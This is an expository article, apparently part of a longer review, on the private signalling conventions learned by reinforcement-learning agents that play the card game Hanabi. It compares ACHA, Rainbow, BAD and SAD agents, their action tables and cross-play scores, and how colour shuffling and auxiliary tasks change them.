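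The second agent's "3" and "4" hints have less definite meanings. After "4", it most often discards the second-oldest card, but in only 32% of cases, compared with 3% overall. It may play or discard the oldest instead. The meanings of these hints may depend more on which cards they touch, or on earlier moves.

Discards also act as signals. When the second agent discards its second-newest card, its partner responds by playing the second-oldest 71% of the time, compared with 6% overall. When it discards its middle card, its partner plays the oldest 53% of the time. These discards are good candidates for private meanings because the only literal information they give about the partner's hand is one more card that it doesn't contain. Discarding also recovers a hint token, while hinting uses one. But the sender gives up a card that might be useful, and each of these two discards makes up only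 about 1% of the agent's actions.

The second agent normally discards its newest card, which accounts for 19 of the 27 percentage points of discards in its table. The first agent does this less often, in about 5% of its actions, and uses the discard as a signal. Its partner then plays its own second-newest card 42% of the time.

Nearly everything the second agent plays is a response to the move just before it. If we multiply each signal's frequency by its response rate, the hints "green" and "white" account for almost all plays of the second-newest card, and "red", "5" and "2" account for almost all plays of the newest. "Yellow", "blue" and a discard of the second-newest card account for about nine in ten plays of the second-oldest card. The agent has a memory of the whole game, but most of its convention is a short list of responses to the partner's last action.

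### What happens when the two codes meet

If the first ACHA agent is paired with the second and hints green, the second plays its second-newest card 99% of the time. A copy of the first agent would almost never play that card, and would discard it 37% of the time. If the hint meant that the card could be discarded, the card probably isn't the next one in its colour's sequence, so the team will probably lose the card and a life.

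In a full game, the first agent would have several chances to make this mistake. The deck has 40 cards left after the deal, and both ACHA agents play or discard on about 60% of their turns, so a game lasts nearly 70 turns. At its usual rate, the first agent would give four or five colour hints. "Green" or "white" would make its partner play the second-newest card, and "red" the newest. The sender intends neither play, and if the card can't be played, the team loses one of its three lives.

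Signals from the second agent to the first fail as well. When the second agent names "5" to get the newest card played, the first agent usually plays the second-newest instead. "Yellow", which should get the second-oldest card played, often leads to a discard. The second agent also routinely discards its newest card, and the first agent may mistake that for a signal to play its own second-newest card.

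This encounter is a reconstruction from the tables, and the agents might behave differently in positions that neither had seen in training. But the measured results for mixed pairs fit this reconstruction. Bard and colleagues trained 50 two-player ACHA agents with identical settings, so that they differed only by chance. About a third got stuck below 15 points. The researchers took the ten that scored best in training, added the best Rainbow agent, and tested every pairing over 1,000 games.

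These agents all averaged at least 20 points when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores fell sharply when they were paired with one another, and some scored essentially zero with every other partner. Bard and colleagues summarise the mixed teams as scoring "only slightly more than zero points". Under strict scoring, a team that loses its third life gets zero, so almost every game ended that way, though the agents may have played some cards correctly first.

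The researchers also paired ACHA agents with the hand-written program SmartBot. SmartBot assumes that its partner follows the same rules it does, but ACHA made moves that those rules exclude. SmartBot crashed in every game, and after simple repairs the pairs still scored only zero.

### Rainbow's main convention

The three Rainbow agents rely mainly on rank hints, which make up about 35% of their actions, while colour hints make up only 4 or 5%. The ACHA agents name colours about three times as often. After a rank hint, a Rainbow agent is likely to play its newest card:

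| Hint | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1" | 50% | 54% | 47% |
| "2" | 52% | 48% | 48% |
| "3" | 47% | 48% | 50% |
| "4" | 37% | 43% | 38% |
| "5" | 28% | 23% | 30% |
| Any action | 17% | 17% | 17% |

Bard and colleagues conclude that a rank hint typically indicates that the newest card is playable. This convention is much less rigid than the second ACHA agent's code. When the partner doesn't play its newest card, it often plays an older one. Overall, the partner plays a card after a rank hint between 66 and 92% of the time. It may be considering which cards the hint touches, as a person would, but the tables don't show whether the hint touched the newest card.

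Even so, hints convey more than their literal content. A hint of "5" leads to a play in at least two thirds of cases in all three runs, although most 5s aren't playable until late in their colour's sequence. A human player would often take the same hint to mean the card is worth saving.

The runs differ in some details. After "2", the first two agents play their second-oldest card more than a fifth of the time and almost never play the middle one. The third agent plays the middle card 15% of the time and almost never the second-oldest. But the agents agree on the main points. They use rank hints for plays and look first at the newest card. Their main convention also treats all colours alike, so separate runs can't diverge by arbitrarily choosing different colours.

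Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, measured how compatible such agents are. They trained five more Rainbow agents for 37.5 to 55 million turns each and paired them in every combination. The agents scored between 17.8 and 19.2 with copies of themselves and between 18.3 and 19.3 with one another. The weakest of the five did better with each of the others than with a copy of itself.

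That compatibility did not extend to other kinds of partner. The researchers used seven simple programs with hand-written rules, two of which were deliberately poor players. The other five scored between 11.8 and 17.2 with one another, but only 2.4 to 8.9 with the Rainbow agents. So playing well with agents from other training runs didn't show that Rainbow had learned to play in a generally understandable way.

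Rainbow seems to depend on its partner acting on its hints. It did best with two programs, VDB and Piers, that play a card if they calculate at least about a 60% chance of success. Every Rainbow agent scored less than 5 with IGGI, a program that plays only cards it knows to be safe. Such a partner will often not respond to hints meant to prompt a play. Rainbow may also misread its partner's hints. IGGI can't lose a life by its own plays, so Rainbow must have lost any lives lost in those games. Canaan and colleagues leave open which problem matters more, and whether Rainbow also uses conventions based on colour.

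### Do Rainbow's colour hints mean anything?

In all three Rainbow runs, a rank hint usually prompts the partner to play a card, and a colour hint usually prompts a discard. Taken together, colour hints are followed by a discard between 60 and 91% of the time, compared with 27 or 28% overall, and hardly ever by a play. The tables therefore don't fully support Bard and colleagues' statement that, when Rainbow agents name a colour, "there is no evidence of specific conventions associated with the color hinted".

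A hint's literal content may explain part of this. Learning the colour of an older card whose rank the player already knows can show that the card is useless. But literal content can't explain why the response depends on the hinted colour. The next table gives the percentage of cases in which the partner discards the newest card, then the percentage in which it discards any card.

| Hint | First run | Second run | Third run |
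|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 3 of 74 | 5 of 60 | 4 of 91 |
| "Yellow" | 8 of 75 | 13 of 76 | 12 of 63 |
| "Green" | 9 of 78 | 17 of 67 | **55 of 81** |
| "White" | 15 of 77 | **60 of 82** | 27 of 71 |
| "Blue" | **37 of 74** | 4 of 66 | 12 of 61 |
| Any action | 14 of 28 | 19 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

In the second run, "white" leads to a discard of the newest card in 60% of cases, while no other colour does so in more than 17%. In the third run, the corresponding colour is green, and "red" leads to a discard of the oldest card 49% of the time. In the first run, blue stands out. This variation is what one would expect if chance had decided which colour was special.

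The unusual colour seems to have the least specific meaning, though. Rainbow agents normally discard their newest card. In the second run, the newest card accounts for 70% of all discards and 73% of those that follow "white", so "white" may mean little more than "discard as usual". The other four colours shift the discard to an older card. Blue shows the same pattern in the first run, where the newest card makes up half of all discards and half of those that follow "blue".

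None of this establishes that the sender uses colours as signals. The second agent might name white when its partner's newest card is safe to lose, which would make the hint a real convention. Or it might name white for an unrelated reason, and the partner's response might be a habit that training never corrected. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing which cards the partner held when it received the hint.

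Both possibilities are plausible because the agents rarely give colour hints. "White" makes up about 2% of the second agent's actions, or roughly one hint per game, and "green" about 1% of the third agent's. "Red" and "blue" each round to zero in the second run. Over 1,000 games, even an action used 1% of the time would occur several hundred times, so a difference as large as 60% against 17% is unlikely to be sampling noise. But a hint that agents give so seldom has little effect on the score, so there is little training pressure to refine its meaning or remove an accidental one.

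It also explains how the runs can disagree about colours and still play well together. Misunderstandings happen only a few times in a game, and they usually lead the partner to discard the wrong card, which is often less serious than playing the wrong card.

### Does a short memory make agents agree?

Bard and colleagues offer two possible reasons why Rainbow runs end up so similar. The first is that Rainbow has no memory beyond the last action. If a hint of "3" means "play your newest card" and the player does something else, then by its next turn the network's input shows only which of its cards are 3s. The hint's private meaning is lost unless the player acts on it immediately. This rules out conventions that develop over several moves and leaves fewer ways for separate runs to differ.

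The second reason is that separate Rainbow runs may start learning from effectively the same score estimates, despite their different random weights. Rainbow learns to estimate the score that each action will lead to. At first it acts largely at random, loses all its lives, and scores zero in every game, so all these estimates move towards zero. That would weaken the small accidental preferences from which arbitrary codes can develop.

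Both explanations are plausible, but neither seems sufficient. The second ACHA agent's colour code needs almost no memory, because the right response to "red" or "green" depends almost entirely on the last action. Rainbow also sees that action, so its network could in principle have used the same code despite its lack of memory. Lacking memory might still make the code harder to discover, or less useful in combination with other conventions.

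Evidence from other experiments is mixed. *Off-Belief Learning* reports that when an agent was trained to prefer colour hints, hiding the last action from its network made training outcomes more consistent. Without that input, an agent can still see what a hint revealed about its cards, but it has no direct record of the hint to attach a private meaning to. In experiments by Forkel and colleagues, however, removing memory seemed to encourage specialised conventions.

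Similar starting values can't be the whole explanation either. SAD also learns by estimating the value of actions, yet Hu and colleagues' SAD agents did very badly with one another. Unlike Rainbow, SAD has a recurrent memory, so the two factors may matter together. SAD also explores differently and trains on a larger scale.

The comparison between Rainbow and ACHA has the same problem. ACHA has a memory, uses a different learning method, and trained on 200 times as many turns. Rainbow's simple convention might be the most its network can learn, or it might be an early stage that longer training would have replaced with something more elaborate and less widely shared. Telling which would require training two sets of agents for the same length of time, identical except that only one has memory, and comparing their tables.

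## What conventions did the Bayesian action decoder learn?

The Bayesian action decoder (BAD) shares one convention with the second ACHA agent: "red" means "play your newest card". For BAD, "yellow" means the same. Most of its other known conventions also concern the newest card, and a player can learn something about that card even when the partner gives no hint about it.

Foerster and colleagues did not publish a conditional action table for BAD. They give response rates for four of the five colours, link to printouts of 100 random games, and print comments that David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, emailed them after studying some of the agent's games. Wu could look up how an action had changed BAD's public belief, which an action table does not show. But he describes his sample as small, is often unsure of a pattern, and comments only on the agent that scored best in testing.

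| Action | Apparent meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hint "red" or "yellow" | Play your newest card | Partner does so next in over 80% of cases |
| Hint that touches the newest card | Play that card, or sometimes keep it | Wu saw this often |
| Some hints on older cards | This card will soon be playable | Wu saw examples and checked the beliefs |
| Hints on every card but one | Play the remaining card | Wu suspected this but wanted more cases |
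| Hint "green" that misses the newest card | Keep your newest card | Wu's examples, all of which he recalled as 5s |
| Hint "white" or "blue" | Unclear | Partner discards the newest card next in over 25% of cases |
| Any action other than a warning | Your newest card is safe to lose | Wu found this very consistent |
| Playing an unplayable card | Unknown | Foerster and colleagues mention it without a frequency |

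### "Red" and "yellow"

The convention for red and yellow is the best supported. The paper doesn't report how often BAD plays its newest card overall, but the figure must be well below 80%. A team makes at most 25 successful plays, and a winning game can last up to 65 turns, so plays from all five slots probably make up less than half of all actions.

The convention is valuable because players usually know least about their newest card, and "red" can get it played for a single hint.

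Having two colours for the same message lets the agent send it more often, because BAD's hints must touch at least one card. A random five-card hand from a full deck has no red card 31% of the time, but lacks both red and yellow only 7% of the time. Ben can also learn something extra from the choice of colour. Wu thought the agent chose between "red", "yellow" and a hint on the newest card itself according to what else it could usefully communicate.

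Foerster and colleagues found that all the best agents they studied used two colours for "play your newest card". The agents may not have learned this independently. In each training population of 30, weaker agents copied the weights of stronger ones, so a convention could have spread from one successful agent to many others. If the best agents did learn it independently, that would be strong evidence that the arrangement is useful. The researchers don't report whether these agents came from separate populations, or whether they all used the same two colours.

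BAD's response rate is also lower than the second ACHA agent's 97% after "red". BAD's signal isn't necessarily less reliable, though, because the published rate counts only the partner's next action. The partner might do something more urgent first, such as protecting a valuable card, and play the newest card a turn later.

### Hints that touch several cards

Wu noticed that BAD also often points out the newest card directly when that card is playable, as people do. He thought it used both colour and rank hints for this.

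When one of these hints touches several cards, it often means that the partner should play more than one of them, in which case the order matters. Suppose Ben's newest card is the red 1 and an older card is the red 2. Both plays succeed if he plays the newest first, but if the two cards were swapped, playing the newest first would lose a life.

In the cases Wu examined, "red" and "yellow" tended to mean "play from newest to oldest", while direct hints more often meant "play from oldest to newest". He didn't think this was fully consistent, and he had too few examples to work out the exact rule. But each time he checked the public belief, it clearly favoured one order. He thought varying the order made sense because it gives the sender more ways to get the right cards played.

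Some hints on older cards suggest that a card is one step away from being playable, such as a blue 3 when the blue 2 is still missing. The partner may be unsure of this at first, but later actions gradually make the correct card more probable. Once someone has played the card before it, the partner may play it without another hint. If such a hint touches several cards, the order again varies.

FireFlower has a similar convention, according to Bard and colleagues. If Ann tells Ben about a playable red 2, he can infer which card it is and immediately tell her about a red 3 in her hand. He expects her to wait until he has played the 2. So learned conventions aren't the only ones that include hints about cards that can't be played yet.

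BAD gives red and yellow hints a special meaning, which makes them harder to use in the ordinary way. If Ben has an older red card that he should play, Ann can't just say "red", because he would play his newest card instead. Wu thought the agent had other conventions for getting older red and yellow cards played, but he doesn't describe them. One possibility is a rank hint.

The least certain play signal on Wu's list works by elimination. Over several turns, the agent sometimes seemed to hint every card in its partner's hand except one, and this sometimes implied that the remaining card was playable.

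### Discarding the newest card

BAD discards its newest card by default, whereas people usually discard their oldest unhinted card. Foerster and colleagues report that BAD also mostly plays from the newest end of its hand.

This is unusual, but some expert human players do the same. Referential Sieve, a system of conventions for two players, makes the newest card the default discard. One advantage, the player sodiumdebt explains in *Referential Sieve and H-group*, is that once the useful 1s are on the table, a newly drawn card is much more likely to be useless than an old one. By then, ten of the other 45 cards are 1s that nobody needs. Most of those are probably still in the deck, while the players have already played the useful 1s from their starting hands.

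The drawback is that the partner has little time to save a valuable card. The player might discard a new card on the next turn under BAD's rule, whereas under the usual human rule it takes several turns to become the oldest, and the partner can warn about it at any point. The same comparison lists this extra time as an advantage of discarding the oldest card, and expert players still disagree about which rule is better. *Turbo v2*, a guide to another two-player system, goes back to discarding the oldest card while trying to keep the main benefit of discarding the newest. As of January 2026, its author considers the system the strongest well-known one that people can play.

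### Warnings

The newest card is always at risk, so BAD needs a way to protect it. Wu identified "green" as one warning. A green hint that doesn't touch the newest card seems to mean that this card is dangerous to discard. It might mean specifically that the card is a 5, since all the examples Wu remembered involved 5s. Losing any 5 makes a perfect score impossible.

BAD can also warn its partner by pointing out the newest card directly, so such a hint can mean "keep this" as well as "play this". Wu doesn't explain how the partner tells the two apart. Sometimes the hint's literal content would be enough, such as a "5" early in the game.

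FireFlower's protective hints normally touch the card at risk, which for that program is the oldest unprotected one. But FireFlower also has a rule that a hint about a useless card protects the cards older than it. Wu wrote these rules to resemble human conventions, so he would have known the idea of protecting one card by hinting at another.

The evidence about white and blue hints is much weaker. After these hints, the partner discards its newest card in over 25% of cases, which may be no more often than usual. A perfect game has at most 17 discards, along with 25 plays and perhaps 20 to 30 hints, so discards make up about a quarter of all actions, and BAD takes most of them from the newest slot. Without an overall frequency for comparison, we can't conclude from the 25% figure that white and blue are discard signals.

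Wu's commentary doesn't mention white or blue, but he thinks BAD has a set of hints for discarding cards other than the newest, which he hadn't worked out. BAD would need something like this because a card that survives its first few turns is no longer the next to be discarded, so a useless one could otherwise stay in the hand for the rest of the game. White and blue might belong to this set, but that is only a guess.

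### What a missing warning means

BAD consistently gives an immediate warning to protect its partner's newest card when that card is a 5 or the last remaining copy of some other card. According to Wu, the partner therefore infers from almost any other action that its newest card is neither.

A constructed example shows how much this can convey. Suppose Ben has just drawn a card that has a 10% chance of being a 5. If it is, Ann will warn him 95% of the time, and if it isn't, she will never give that warning. She does something else. The chance that Ben's card is a 5 is now:

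(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 0.6%

Ben learns about his newest card in addition to whatever Ann's action meant, whether she played a card, discarded one or gave a hint about something else. This extra message doesn't use a hint token of its own.

The message works, however, only because Ann would have interrupted her plans to protect a valuable card. Each time Ben draws one, she has to spend a turn and a token protecting it, even if she had a better use for them.

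BAD's rule of discarding the newest card also makes the inference stronger, because Ann has to protect a new 5 at once. If players discarded their oldest card, she could wait several turns, so Ben would learn little if she didn't mention a 5 straight away.

Wu found an exception for when both players know that Ben holds a card that is completely safe to discard, such as a second copy of a card already on the table. They expect him to discard that card, so his newest one is in no immediate danger. Ann doesn't need to protect it, and Ben no longer takes the lack of a warning as proof that it is safe to discard.

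Referential Sieve has a similar exception. According to its guide *The Chop*, a player with a safe action available has no default discard, and otherwise the partner should make sure the newest card is safe to lose. People designed this combination of rules, and BAD seems to have learned something close to it through training.

The inference should also fail when the team has no hint tokens. Ann then can't give a warning hint, so Ben learns nothing from not getting one.

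### Deliberate misplays and extra information

Foerster and colleagues write that BAD sometimes tries to play an unplayable card to signal information to its partner. A failed play loses the card, just as a discard does, but it also loses a life and doesn't return a hint token. If the agent does this deliberately, the information must be worth more than the life and the hint token.

That is possible because a team that finishes with one life scores the same as a team that finishes with three. But the paper gives no examples and doesn't report how often this happens or what the partner learns. A deliberate misplay is also hard to tell from a mistake without checking whether the agent had good reason to think the card was playable.

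Discards can also convey unexpected information. In one game, Wu saw a discard that implied that a particular card in the partner's hand was almost certainly red. According to Wu, the agent would almost certainly have done something else if the card had not been red. The information had no immediate use, because the red card wasn't playable yet and the partner was unlikely to discard it soon.

He considers such extra information the least human part of BAD's play. People usually discard a card because it seems the least useful, not because a card in someone else's hand is red. Even so, he saw fewer cases than he might have expected, especially among plays and discards. He points out that players have to play and discard very often, whatever their partner holds. If each of those actions also had to describe the partner's hand, players would often have to make a worse move to send the right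 message.

### One hint, step by step

The following example uses an invented rule and invented percentages to show how BAD's public belief can turn a colour hint into an instruction to play.

It is the first turn, so only 1s are playable. From oldest to newest, Ben holds a white 3, a red 4, a green 2, a yellow 4 and a blue 1. Ann hints "red", which applies only to his second-oldest card.

1. Before the hint, the public belief about Ben's newest card simply reflects the deck. Fifteen of the 50 cards are 1s, so the chance that it is playable is 30%. The chance that it is a blue 1 is 6%.
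2. The literal content of the hint rules out red for the newest card. That leaves 40 possible cards, of which 12 are 1s. The chance that the card is playable is still exactly 30%, and the chance of a blue 1 rises slightly, to 7.5%.
3. Both players know the rule Ann is following. Suppose that, among the hands that fit the literal content, it tells her to say "red" in 80% of those where the newest card is a 1 and in 5% of the others. BAD samples 3,000 possible hands. About 900 have a 1 in the newest slot and 2,100 do not. It keeps the hands for which the rule prescribes "red", which leaves about 720 of the first group and 105 of the second.
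4. The newest card is a 1 in 720 of the remaining 825 hands, or 87%. BAD then mixes in 1% of the belief without conventions, which barely changes the result. The chance of a blue 1 is now about 22%, and each of the other three possible 1s is equally likely.

Ben plays the card. He still doesn't know its colour, but he doesn't need to. Ann has made the same calculation, so she knows what he now believes and can use that to plan her next move.

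All the useful information came from the third step. The card Ann pointed out was a red 4, which was irrelevant to what Ben should do next.

### How much of the information comes from conventions?

Foerster and colleagues estimated how much players learn in this way over whole games. They let BAD play and compared three versions of the public belief, which they call V0, V1 and V2. Each version gives a probability for every card that might be in a slot. Before rescaling so that these add up to 1, the probabilities are proportional to the following:

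- V0: copies left × fit with hints
- V1: (copies left − copies expected in other slots) × fit with hints
- V2: (copies left − copies expected in other slots) × fit with hints × likelihood of past actions

"Fit with hints" is 1 if the card is compatible with the literal content of all hints about that slot and 0 otherwise. V1 improves on V0 by considering the slots together. If Ben probably holds the blue 5 in one slot, for example, it becomes less likely to be in another. The calculation has to run several times because every change to one slot affects the rest. V2 is BAD's own belief, including the small share of V1 mixed in to keep it stable. Only V2 uses what the players' choices of action imply.

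The researchers used cross entropy to measure how well each version predicted the true hands. Cross entropy is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the belief gave to the card actually in the slot. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A belief that gives the true card a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one that gives it a quarter scores 2 bits, so lower is better. In the constructed example, the probability of the blue 1 rises from 7.5% to about 22%, which lowers the score for that slot from 3.7 to 2.2 bits.

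V1 did somewhat better than V0, and V2 did much better than either. Foerster and colleagues conclude from this comparison that roughly 40% of the information comes from conventions and the rest from literal content and card counting.

The paper describes the result in two ways that don't mean quite the same thing: as 40% less uncertainty than with literal content alone (in the introduction) and as 40% of the information (in the results section). Suppose a player starts with 4.6 bits of uncertainty about a card, which is about right for a full deck. Literal content and counting reduce this to 2.5 bits, and conventions reduce it further to 1.5. Conventions then remove 40% of the remaining uncertainty but supply only 1 of the 3.1 bits the player learns, or 32%. If conventions instead reduced the uncertainty from 3.5 bits to 2.1, the reduction would still be 40%, but they would supply 56% of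 the information. Cross entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, so the introduction's version is closer to what the researchers measured.

The estimate also counts as "convention" everything a player can infer from the partner's choice of action. Some of these inferences rely on private meanings, such as "yellow" for "play your newest card", and others on ordinary reasoning, such as Ben's conclusion in the opening example that Ann would hardly waste a hint on a red 4. The comparison can't separate the two, so it doesn't show that 40% of BAD's information is in a code that outsiders can't read.

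Players would not necessarily lose 40% of their information if they gave up conventions. The agents in these games chose hints for what they implied, which often meant the hints literally revealed less. Players who relied only on literal content would choose different hints that literally revealed more.

Finally, a bit of information about a card's identity isn't always useful. The red card that Wu noticed counts towards the total although nobody could act on it. The hint in the constructed example almost settles what Ben should do, but leaves four likely identities for his card. Research on SAD agents suggests that this second case may be common. For *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022), Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues trained models to predict hidden cards from several agents' games, then tested the models on a new agent. The models tended to do better when the new agent could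 play well with one of the training agents. With SAD agents, this pattern was clearer when the models predicted whether a card was playable, discardable or neither than when they predicted its exact identity. The researchers take this as a sign that SAD's conventions mainly convey how a player can use a card. If BAD's conventions do the same, a measure based on identity could understate their value.

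The convention gap avoids part of this difficulty because it depends on whether plays succeed. Unlike the belief comparison, though, it doesn't account for the cards that players keep or discard.

### Wu's verdict on BAD's play

Wu found most of BAD's hints sensible. He could explain many of them in human terms and expected that a larger sample would let him explain more. Only a few led to inferences that struck him as really strange. BAD's conventions were mostly consistent, even where he hadn't worked out their exact meanings. He notes that an agent could in principle learn conventions that change completely depending on whether the turn number is divisible by three.

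The judgement is encouraging, but Wu is an expert who could study finished games alongside the agent's beliefs. A person playing with the agent would have to understand each hint before the next move.

He was most impressed by BAD's early game, which he called "really quite beautiful". He thought its conventions there were far more efficient than natural human ones, though not necessarily better than artificial systems that people design as codes.

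He also admired how the agent keeps track of what it has inferred. It may conclude that its newest card is safe to lose. As the card gets older, other actions reveal more about it, and each turn that nobody asks for it to be played can rule out more possibilities, until only a few remain. By the middle of the game, both players often know almost everything that matters about their own hands. A person could follow each of these inferences separately but would find it hard to remember them all.

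Wu saw weaknesses when the team had few or no hint tokens left. BAD strongly prefers to discard in these positions, which earns a token back but was sometimes a mistake. In the kind of position he describes, the players could have played several cards they already knew about, including 5s, which would also have returned tokens. The partner could also have discarded safely, whereas the agent's discard lost a card that might have been useful later.

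BAD's way of protecting cards may help explain this preference. With no tokens, neither player can save the other's newest card with a hint, so getting a token back is usually urgent. The agent may have learned to do so as a general habit and failed to recognise the exceptions. It also doesn't calculate ahead, as Wu points out. FireFlower, by contrast, considers its own possible actions and its partner's likely replies before it moves.

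The other weakness was the endgame. In one game, both players knew, or had inferred with high confidence, which of their cards were playable. They had plenty of hint tokens and only needed to play these cards and draw the few that were missing. Instead, one of them gave a hint with no apparent purpose. Wu looked at the public belief and found that the hint had mainly made the partner more confident of something false about a card. The partner then discarded a useful 4, although another copy was still in the deck.

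Even a perfect Bayesian update sometimes makes the truth look less likely, because updating improves beliefs only on average. A misleading hint therefore doesn't prove that the calculation was wrong. But the players had no reason to risk misleading each other when they already knew what to do.

The mistakes lower the score only slightly on average. Discarding the first copy of the 4 would normally matter only if the second turned out to be the last card in the deck, because there would then be no time to play the 5 after it. With ten cards left, the chance of that is one in ten. Wu suggests that this may be why the agent never learned to avoid such errors. Training strengthens behaviour in proportion to its effect on the score, so it does little to correct a mistake that loses a tenth of a point on average, which is far less than a bad convention loses in the early game.

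Fukushima and Puphal later measured the convention gap for off-belief learning agents and for people. Both relied on conventions most in the middle of the game, but people also used them earlier and later than the agents did. Weak training pressure near the end of the game could partly explain why the agents stop sooner, but it wouldn't explain why they start later.

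## What conventions did the simplified action decoder learn, and what changes them?

Hu and Foerster introduced the simplified action decoder (SAD) to raise scores, and their paper focuses on those. The evidence about its conventions comes from later studies of SAD agents, chiefly one by Hu and colleagues, who wanted agents that could play with unfamiliar partners. Their comparison of four ways to train SAD shows which differences in convention between runs disappear when the training changes and which remain.

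### One hint, two meanings

Hu and colleagues first trained 12 plain SAD agents, three for each of four versions of the network, starting each from different random weights. The versions differ in whether the network has one or two ordinary layers before its memory, and in whether an extra connection lets information bypass the memory. Every pair of agents then played 10,000 games. The researchers also recorded 1,000 self-play games for the agent that did best with the others and for its worst partner, and tabulated how often each hint led to each play or discard.

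One of these two agents hints the fifth colour (the researchers number the colours) to mean "discard your oldest card", but its partner takes the hint to mean "play your second-oldest card". The sender has no reason to check whether the second-oldest card is playable, so the partner may well lose a life.

The 12 plain SAD agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but only 2.52 in cross-play. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested the same 12 agents and found that mixed pairs lost all three lives in 87.2% of games. They scored those games as zero, so the 12.8% of games that pairs survived must have averaged nearly 20 points. Most of the drop in score therefore comes from plays that lose lives.

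Agents can learn private colour codes without SAD's special input, the partner's greedy action. Muglich and colleagues also trained ten agents by independent Q-learning, which lacks that input, and picked one at random to examine. That agent used the fourth colour to mean "discard your oldest card". The ten agents scored 10.53 with one another.

### What colour shuffling removes

Colour shuffling disrupts such codes. At the start of each training game, each player gets its own random relabelling of the five colours, which lasts until the game ends, so Ann's red might be Ben's green. When Ann hints "red", Ben sees her indicate the same cards, but he sees them, and every other card that is red to Ann, as green. He still learns just as much from the literal content of the hint, but a meaning attached to one particular colour will usually be lost.

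Such meanings would usually fail under shuffling, as the second ACHA agent's code shows. Among its colour hints, only "red" meant "play your newest card", so the partner would understand it one time in five. "Green" and "white" shared a meaning, so either would work two times in five. The rest of the time, the partner would play the wrong card. An agent trained with shuffling would soon find the code too dangerous to use.

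Hu and colleagues illustrate the principle with a simpler game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine and score the full point with their training partner, but separate runs rarely settle on the same lever. If training relabels the nine at random, choosing one of them scores only 1/9 of a point on average. The agents therefore learn to choose the tenth lever, which scores 0.9 every time, including with partners from other runs.

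In general terms, let J(A, B) be the average score when strategy A plays with strategy B. The two training methods then maximise different quantities:

- self-play: J(A, A)
- colour shuffling: the average of J(A, recoloured A) over all 120 relabellings

Hu and colleagues prove that the second quantity equals the score of two players who have each independently recoloured strategy A at random. Colour shuffling therefore prepares an agent for a partner from another run that has learned the same code in different colours, but not for one that has learned a different kind of code.

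They trained 12 agents with colour shuffling, 12 with the auxiliary task from Hu and Foerster's work, and 12 with both:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent | Worst agent's average with the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 | about 0 |
| SAD with colour shuffling | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 | about 0.5 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 | about 0.5 |
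| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 | about 20 |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Twelve agents make 132 pairs if we count who moves first, and removing one agent leaves 110, so we can work out how the removed agent did from the difference between the two averages.

Colour shuffling raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and barely lowered the self-play score. Hu and colleagues studied the action table of the best agent trained this way and played with it themselves. They concluded that it tends to name a colour either to tell the partner to save a card or to narrow down a card's identity before a rank hint. It no longer used colours as arbitrary commands. They write that experienced players don't usually use colour hints this way, but that the convention is easy to understand.

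### What colour shuffling leaves

One of the colour-shuffled agents scored almost nothing with the other eleven. It is probably the one Hu and colleagues describe as the best agent's worst partner. That partner uses a hint of any colour to mean "play your newest card". Relabelling the colours doesn't affect this convention, so colour shuffling can't discourage it. The first ACHA agent's convention, in which every colour seems to suggest discarding the second-newest card, would survive colour shuffling for the same reason.

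A code could also define a colour by its role in the game. For example, hinting the colour of the last card played could mean "discard your oldest card". This would work under any relabelling of the colours, because the labels stay fixed within a game. Hu and colleagues don't report a code like this, but nothing in the method rules it out.

Colour shuffling also doesn't fully stop agents from treating colours differently. Muglich and colleagues devised a way to impose colour symmetry on a trained network. They give it the same position under several relabellings of the colours, translate each answer back into the original colours, and average the answers. This wouldn't change the play of a network that already treated all colours alike. But with ten relabellings, it raised the colour-shuffled agents' cross-play score from 15.32 to 16.48, so some of them must still have favoured particular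 colours.

The same treatment did little for plain SAD, whose cross-play score rose only from 2.52 to 3.61. This small gain doesn't show that colours were a minor part of the problem, because averaging can remove a colour convention without putting a useful one in its place. Suppose an agent plays its newest card after "red" and discards its oldest after "green". Averaging makes it respond to both hints with the same mixture of the two actions, which treats the colours symmetrically but makes the hints useless as signals. Muglich and colleagues similarly note that averaging very different behaviours can produce nearly random play. Shuffling colours during training gives an agent the chance to learn a different code, which averaging a finished agent cannot do.

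### Rank-based and colour-based agents

The players still have to decide which kind of hint should mean "play". Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, found that agents trained with colour shuffling tend to settle on rank hints. In their example, the red 1 and red 2 are on the table and the partner has just drawn the red 3. The agent hints "3", and the partner plays the card, assuming it is red. Only two of the ten 3s in the deck are red, so a partner who could see no other 3s and took the hint literally would expect the play to have a one in five chance of success.

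An equivalent convention would use "red" for the same purpose, but Cui and colleagues had difficulty getting agents to learn it unprompted. They therefore gave the agent a bonus of 0.25 points for every colour hint until training converged, then removed the bonus and trained for another 24 hours. The finished agent still communicated mainly through colours. By then, both players relied on colour hints, so even without the bonus, neither would have gained by being the only one to switch to rank hints.

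The extra reward produced the preference for colours, but it also made results inconsistent across separate runs. Cui and colleagues made the outcome repeatable by hiding the partner's last action from the network, the measure mentioned earlier in connection with Rainbow's short memory. They describe that input as a shortcut to arbitrary conventions. The network doesn't strictly need it, because it has a memory and can work out the last action from what has changed on the table. Cui and colleagues don't report how much hiding the input helped.

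The two kinds of agent play badly together. Five colour-shuffled agents averaged 21.77 with one another but 4.05 with the colour-based agent. Both conventions would make sense to a person and neither favours a particular colour, so two agents can fail together even when neither uses a convention as strange as "the fifth colour means discard your oldest card".

### Predicting which cards are playable

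Training SAD to also predict which cards are playable or discardable, without colour shuffling, raised its cross-play score to 17.65, slightly more than colour shuffling did. Hu and colleagues suggest that this auxiliary task encourages all the agents to act on literal information and confident predictions.

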